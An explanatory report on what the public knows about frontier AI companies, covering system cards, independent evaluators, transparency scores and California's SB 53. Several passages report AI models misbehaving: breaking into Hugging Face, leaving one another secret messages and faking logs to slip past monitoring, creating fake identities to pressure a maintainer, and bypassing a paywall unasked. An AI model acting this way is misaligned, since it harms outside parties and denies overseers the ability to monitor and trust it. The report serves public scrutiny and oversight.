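# Public knowledge of AI development and the role of independent journalism in oversight of AI companies

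## Who knows what about AI development

A handful of frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their employees learn what a new model can do, and what went wrong in testing it, before almost anyone else. Only some of this knowledge ever becomes public, through company documents, legal filings, leaks or news stories. Inside information means facts that a company's staff know but the company has not published.

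Independent journalism is one way for the public to learn about AI development. Journalism is independent when its subjects, owners and funders do not decide what reporters cover or write. Regulators, courts and company boards also oversee AI companies, as do outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. Each of these sees a different part of what the companies do.

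### Kinds of inside information and their holders

Seven kinds of inside information bear most directly on the public. The holders below are the usual ones, and arrangements differ between companies.

| Kind of information | Who usually has it | What usually reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Research staff and executives; sometimes outside evaluators and government testers | Company announcements and leaks |
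| Training data and computing power | Engineering staff; suppliers of chips and data centres know part of it | Broad descriptions and outsiders' estimates |
| Safety test results | Safety staff and executives; evaluators, for the tests they ran | The results the company selects |
| Incidents | The staff who noticed; victims, if there are any; sometimes a government body | Whatever the company or the victim discloses |
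| Use of AI in AI research | Research staff and executives | Occasional company statements |
| Finances | Executives, the board, investors and tax authorities | Some official filings, and figures that insiders pass to reporters |
| Lobbying | Policy staff, hired lobbyists and the officials they meet | Registered spending, and now and then a letter |

Different employees know different things. Someone who prepares training data may never hear about a meeting with a senator. A board of directors mostly learns what executives present to it, and investors are usually better placed to ask for financial accounts than for test results.

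Governments have scattered information about AI development, often because a company wants something from them. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to defend its plan to change its corporate structure, and assured him that its charitable mission remained its "North Star" (OpenAI, 2025). Officials who receive such letters learn the company's arguments, which the public may see much later or never.

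An insider's opinion differs from inside information, though the two often arrive together. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* recounts that the investor David Sacks, a close ally of President Trump, asked on the podcast *All-In* what evidence Coxon had brought that others did not already have. Sacks is not a neutral party, but the question was fair. Coxon was in a position to know what a company's staff privately believe, and those beliefs are worth knowing, but readers cannot check his account as they could a test result or a dated incident.

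### A short history of openness and secrecy

The secrecy is fairly new. Albergotti (2024), in the Semafor news report *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, attributed the earlier openness partly to recruitment. For about a decade, large technology companies had drawn academics away from universities by offering high pay and promising they could keep publishing.

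The best-known paper from that period is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The paper lists the training data, a standard public collection of about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and a larger one for French. The researchers trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and the larger version of the model took three and a half days. The paper also gives that model's size (213 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), the formula for varying the learning rate, an estimate of the total computation and a link to the code. A university group with a similar machine could have repeated the main experiment within a week or so.

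OpenAI had by then made openness part of its purpose. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit laboratory, free of financial obligations, whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It would also share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) contrasted this with corporate laboratories, which often published papers but let commercial interests guide their research. The promise was narrower than its later reputation. OpenAI committed to encouraging publication but did not guarantee it, and the post made no pledge about accounts, safety tests or accidents.

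ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and a race to sell the technology followed. In March 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which omitted the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training, the make-up of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. One chart shows how accurately OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but even this chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the smallest models used a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computing power, but not how much GPT-4 used.

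OpenAI published much else about GPT-4, including exam scores, known weaknesses and a long system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It also planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh the reasons for secrecy against the scientific value of disclosure. OpenAI would therefore choose which outsiders knew more than the public.

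Albergotti reported that by February 2024 the leading firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company about plans to publish, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was then the exception, with public research and partly open models. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University had helped set up the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. He pointed out that large companies still published many papers, but fewer that explained how their most advanced models worked, so a simple count of publications would not have shown the change.

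In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies also protested in an open letter. *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy* (Revanur, 2024) supports the letter on behalf of a youth movement for AI safety.

One of OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy was competition, which is a plausible motive for hiding a training method that a rival could copy, but a weaker excuse for hiding an accident. The other was safety. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, argued that bad actors could download an openly released model, disable its safety features and use it to cause harm. This is an argument against releasing the model itself, and it has much less force against publishing the model's size or the result of a safety test. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon, however, would also be dangerous.

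### Why citizens need the information

Voters choose between candidates who would regulate AI differently, and legislators write the rules, whether or not they know much about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, hold quite different positions in the debate over AI policy, but they argued together that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building. Transformer's 2025 essay *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quotes them and adds that a company could put on the market a model able to help make biological weapons without politicians or the public knowing. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own models were close to giving non-experts that kind of help.

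Buyers have a narrower need, which is to know whether a model was tested for safety before they adopt it. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. During those weeks, a business or school considering Gemini 2.5 Pro could not tell whether Google had tested it for dangerous abilities. Transformer concedes that Google may have technically kept its earlier promise to the White House, which arguably set no deadline.

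Consent is harder, because it concerns people who may never have chosen to use AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on text from the internet but withheld the details of the dataset, so a writer cannot tell from the report whether it includes her work. People who live near a planned data centre are in a similar position. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of about 1,300 American adults, found that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Residents could judge a proposal better if they knew what the company planned to run there and how much power it expected to use.

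One reader replied to the Transformer essay that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and that the hard part is letting outsiders scrutinise a company without leaking sensitive material to its rivals or to hostile states. That risk is a good reason to keep training methods and the details of dangerous tests confidential, but it does little to justify silence about finances, lobbying or most incidents.

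### From the company to the reader

For the public to learn about an event inside an AI company, there has to be a document or a witness, a reporter has to find and check that evidence, and a news outlet has to publish the story. A distributor, such as a search engine, a social network or a chatbot, then puts the story in front of readers. Many distributors belong to platform companies, firms such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft whose services others need to reach an audience or run their business. Several of these firms also build AI models.

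A story can fail at any point between the witness and the reader. The witness may have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing confidential information. The outlet may lack the money to pursue the story, or may earn some of its income by licensing its articles to an AI company. The reader may see only an AI summary of the news from a chatbot or search engine and never open the article.

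Sometimes the public learns of an incident from the company itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a large online repository of open-source AI. State and federal lawmakers of both parties called for investigations and legal action. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the incident was the first alarm about AI for many Americans. The account people heard depended on the outlet. On the technology show *TBPN*, which OpenAI had bought that spring for more than $100 million, one host said that fear creates openings for commercial solutions. The break-in also had a victim outside the company, which made it harder to hide than an incident inside a developer's own network, where every witness may work for the company.

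The public learned about OpenAI's dealings with the California attorney general through a reporter. Obsolete's exclusive, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, reported the company's formal arguments and compared them with an email in which OpenAI's representatives offered partnership to members of a coalition of non-profit groups. By Obsolete's reading, OpenAI's formal letter implied that the same coalition was acting in bad faith. Neither the attorney general nor the coalition could have seen that contrast from its own correspondence alone.

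Reporters, unlike courts, cannot compel a witness to testify or a private company to hand over documents. In *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026), OpenAI complained that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had published selected snippets from the private journal of Greg Brockman, one of its founders. Musk had obtained the journal through legal discovery, the procedure by which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. But discovery had its own drawback, since the public first saw the journal in passages Musk had chosen, and then in OpenAI's rebuttal.

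Anyone can read official filings, but they become public late. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024. The form became public in November 2025, at least ten months after the end of the year it covered. The change does not establish that OpenAI does less safety work, but it gives reporters a good question to ask the company, which does not have to answer.

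### What the public knows and wants

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and that 96% had heard at least a little. (Pew changed the wording slightly in 2026.) In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, about 43% reported "a lot" or "a great deal". These figures measure only self-reported exposure. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, 29% of respondents named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. About half do not use chatbots.

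The public seems to know much less about the companies. Verasight polled 1,690 adults in June for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and asked whom they trusted more to judge an Anthropic model's safety, the US government or Anthropic. About 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A third said they could not judge whether the industry's own proposals for regulation served the public or the companies.

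In the same poll, 89% favoured making AI companies publish the safety test results of their most powerful systems. That number is probably somewhat inflated, because the reported answers range only from strong support to strong opposition, without a "not sure" option, and many respondents chose that answer where it was available. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, is better evidence of what people want, because its question included a trade-off. It found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Only 24% had "a lot" of or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies.

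People who distrust the companies' leaders need another source of information about the companies, but 51% of respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey thought AI would make online news and information less accurate over the next ten years, while 12% expected it to improve accuracy.

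## What AI companies choose to publish

The system card is usually the first place to look for how a company tested its newest model. Companies also publish safety frameworks, risk reports and occasionally accounts of accidents, and they let some outside evaluators examine their models and write about them. Laws now require some of this, but the companies still choose most of the content.

### System cards

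A company's staff write the system card and normally publish it on the day they release the model. They often include results from outside testers. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave several organisations early versions of it, some with fewer safeguards, and let some testers read its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this text can reveal a model deliberately doing badly on a test. For the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested the model for strategic deception and sabotage.

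OpenAI decides how much of outside testers' findings to publish. The company wrote in a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, that it reports these findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

Even when a model card is published on time, it comes after the company has decided to release the model. Companies sometimes publish results late, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or publish no card, as with GPT-4.1. Transformer quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose a dangerous new ability close to the time they notice it, so that others can prepare.

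A published result can also leave the main question open. One independent analyst praised OpenAI for sharing its biological-risk tests of o1-preview, a 2024 model, but could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could either. OpenAI's tests also missed a fault in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted it, which is possible, though nobody can check that now.

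A bigger gap is that cards describe a model as it is at release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointed out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since it was trying to become an evaluator working inside the companies. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, because a company may never write a card for a model it doesn't release.

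### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company publishes it separately from any model and revises it whenever it chooses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, defines a "High" level of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Google uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

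These definitions are useful because readers can hold a company to them. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to test whether a malicious user could push the model to the High level. It asked outside experts to criticise the method, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which is more explanation than most safety decisions get.

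Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who follows the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most frameworks were "inadequate, barely better than nothing". Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (Transformer's main backer), feared that if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, companies would not have time to prepare safeguards and would break their policies, at least in spirit. Outsiders would therefore need to know when a model was getting close to a threshold, and a framework does not provide that information.

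Anthropic's risk reports come closer to supplying it. The company uses them to assess the dangers of its models, including how far AI is speeding up its own research. It published a redacted version of its latest report in August 2026 and gave the private version to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR had reviewed an earlier pilot report in 2025, using internal documents, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees.

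In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures. The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the pace had not doubled.

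In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had found a similar gap in October, when it reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently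 ruling out misalignment".

In both cases, the withheld material was less reassuring than the published text. This is a reason to doubt that redaction is neutral, even when each deletion has a legitimate purpose, though two cases from one company are limited evidence. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR report them.

### Incidents

AI companies have no common format or schedule for announcing incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not the law required it to. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much earlier in development than the final model versions that outside evaluators had usually tested. Those tests could not have caught it. Without a separate announcement, people who relied on system cards would have learned of the break-in late, if at all.

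When an AI company announces an incident, it still controls the evidence. On July 28, METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which an AI agent acts against human intent. The outline covers the questions an investigation should answer and the access it might require. Outsiders can do this work only if the company gives them access.

Other incidents in 2026 became public in different ways. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mainly summarizes a METR report, but the site also covered two incidents involving Anthropic's models. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic described the conduct, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence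 of real-world harm. Axios reported the other incident. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect Georgia vote totals for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to. The company said the model had not touched any individual voter's records.

All three incidents involved somebody outside the company: Hugging Face, the software maintainer, and whoever ran the Georgia data service. Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that involved no outsiders.

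### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps, depending on their contracts. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers. Testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements and get written approval before publishing. The terms of the agreement were confidential, as was anything testers learned from an unreleased model, including their own results. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, offered to pay its testers, and never made payment depend on the result. METR and Apollo published work under this system, but readers could not know what other work OpenAI had not approved.

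For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of product releases.

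In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and it wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

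OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week project on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

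| | Anthropic's terms with METR | OpenAI's terms with Transluce and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with "employee-like" access, company equipment and internal tools | Access limited to each project; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Control of the report | METR writes it, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators write it; Transluce has editorial control |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential material; Apollo's terms rule out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable |
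| Unreleased models | METR has published conclusions about Anthropic's internal progress | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Conversations with staff | METR held about fifteen interviews for its November report | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it publishes what employees told it |
| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Both can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions; Transluce will list the access OpenAI refused |

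OpenAI's new terms are better than its old ones in at least one respect, because the evaluators can now tell readers what they agreed to. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors will be able to see any misleading redaction OpenAI requests.

The ban on results from internal-only models is a serious weakness. The model that broke into Hugging Face was experimental. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI never releases, it could not include the finding in its public report.

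Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed, but he welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it and the evaluators were credible. He was less convinced by Goodfire's role. It looked to him a lot like contract work, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience.

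Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a large report, so its weaknesses are easier to see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

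METR could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check how good the 80% guess is. METR published a table of what it could not discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

According to METR's account of the process, which Bot Mutiny summarises, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The public still does not have that figure, though Anthropic was not suppressing a bad result, since METR had not reached any conclusion on the subject. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so even an evaluator that no company can veto may have a reason to soften its criticism.

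METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work. Readers seldom get this much detail about the people who carried out a safety assessment.

### Measuring disclosure across companies

The evaluators' reports cover a few companies in depth, while *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on the same 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The indicators include the company's five largest sources of licensed training data and whether it has a published policy to protect whistleblowers.

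Two members of the team scored every company separately on every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then reply with corrections or new information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The scores measure disclosure and are weak evidence of how companies behave. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and naming the supplier that has it.

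The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, both improved.

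The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change, because the team rewrote the test. It kept only nine indicators as they were, adapted 36 and introduced 55 new ones. It also made the standards stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 index also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49.

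Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, and they disclosed new information on almost 17 indicators each. In 2025 only 30% agreed, and the team had to write the reports for Anthropic, Mistral and four others from public sources. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Rankings are easier to compare across years than averages, since all the companies are scored on the same questions in a given year. Of the six companies scored in all three editions of the Index, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025.

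Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They averaged 9.2 points out of 34 for disclosure of the resources behind a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Companies do disclose some information about their data. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes Anthropic's statements that it crawls the web, uses data from its own products, licenses data, obtains data from human annotators and generates data internally, and that its crawler avoids password-protected pages.

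Most companies publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but usually without the detail an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately discloses how far the training data overlaps with the tests. This is a basic omission, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable.

The Index is already out of date. It covers the companies' flagship models from May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the team finished it before either company agreed to host evaluators on the terms described above.

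### The case for secrecy

In October 2026 Anthropic defended withholding some safety information on the grounds that it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. OpenAI had given much the same reasons for withholding information in its GPT-4 report.

The commercial argument for withholding research has merit. If a company publishes a faster way to train models, it gives the method to every other developer, including those with weaker safeguards. That could speed up a race that many people in the industry now want to slow down. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that opens up alone also puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals can read what it publishes and keep their own methods secret.

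IBM's score shows that a large company can answer nearly all of the Index's questions and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so without hurting its business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, and the Index's most open firms all have that kind of customer. IBM's models are also not the ones competitors most want to copy.

Anthropic and OpenAI are a closer match. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on every subject OpenAI did except two, its rewards for people who report bugs and its policy on keeping user data. It also disclosed enough on other subjects where OpenAI did not. Anthropic was still one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history, so OpenAI could probably have matched its disclosures without much harm. But because both companies revealed almost nothing about how they build their models, the comparison doesn't show whether publishing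 training methods would be dangerous or commercially harmful.

The commercial argument is harder to apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which let anyone download the flagship models that the Index scored but averaged only about 30 points. Competition may still explain part of this secrecy, because a rival that has the finished model does not know how it was made. Legal risk is probably another motive for hiding the training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a published list of sources would help future plaintiffs.

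Security is a stronger reason to withhold at least some kinds of information. A detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it. Sharing the account only with evaluators does not remove the danger, because each organisation that holds it is another target. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

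Companies can often deal with this by fixing a problem before publishing the finding, and by leaving out the instructions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they disclosed that the system had weaknesses on and before July 21, and that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this. The public learned that the monitoring had been flawed, which is what it most needed to know. Many of the items in the Index, such as a company's water use, its whistleblower policy or how often it acts against misuse, also seem unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor.

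Some evidence would help a company's rivals, but the public also needs it. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators read it and share their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values such evaluators but thinks the evidence itself should be public. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what accounts should contain. But researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies make few claims about this that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop proper standards while they have to rely on someone else's private judgement.

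METR's November report is a good example of the difficulty. METR could not publish estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things. A competitor would want those estimates, and so would a legislator deciding whether AI development should slow down.

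## What the law makes AI companies disclose

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to publish some of the documents they used to publish by choice. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law of its kind. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws require companies to publish some information on their websites and send the rest to officials, who mostly have to keep it confidential.

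### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that it would regulate only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

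The computing threshold is simple but crude, because a company with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model and stay below it. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, lists ten subjects the framework has to cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The law doesn't set danger thresholds or prescribe tests. If a company makes a significant change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

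A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new frontier model available to others. Smaller developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing anything about its safety tests, which this rule would have prohibited if the model was over the computing threshold.

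Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
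- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time, however many it harms, as well as a fall in a company's share price.

The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or bodily injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The second is death or bodily injury that results from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk,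 unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The public cannot request these reports because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The same exemption covers the summaries that large developers send the office, normally every three months, about the risks of models they use internally. The incident rules gave the public nothing to read in the law's first year. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines the information on incidents and omits the companies' names.

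Earlier drafts of the bill would have required companies to disclose more to the public. An analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee lists the changes lawmakers made before passing it. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. The last change reduced public knowledge the most, because system cards leave out the same information.

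Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. San Francisco Public Press noted that the law gives the state no authority to review the redactions, whereas Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill would have let the attorney general see unredacted plans.

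Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and it covers missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failure to follow the company's own framework. Companies of this size can easily afford the fine, but a public lawsuit might still harm them.

### Why the law missed the Hugging Face break-in

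The first serious test of the reporting requirement came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

That is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. It is less clear under the rule on deception. A report by METR and Redwood Research, published after the hearing, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring.

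KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. The stronger reason is probably the requirement that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether it did is debatable, but the company makes that judgement first and holds the evidence.

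Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the attack, the public would have learned little from the report. OpenAI would have sent a short description to an office that must limit who reads such material, and the incident might have appeared, anonymized, in a combined report the following year. The public learned of the attack within weeks because Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had breached its systems, and OpenAI admitted days later that its models were responsible. Other cases took longer to become public. Mission Local notes that Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

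State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was more critical of how it came about. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", Wiener told Mission Local, because the bill had several ways to trigger state involvement. His claim is plausible, though he was running for Congress at the time and had good reason to defend his original bill. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

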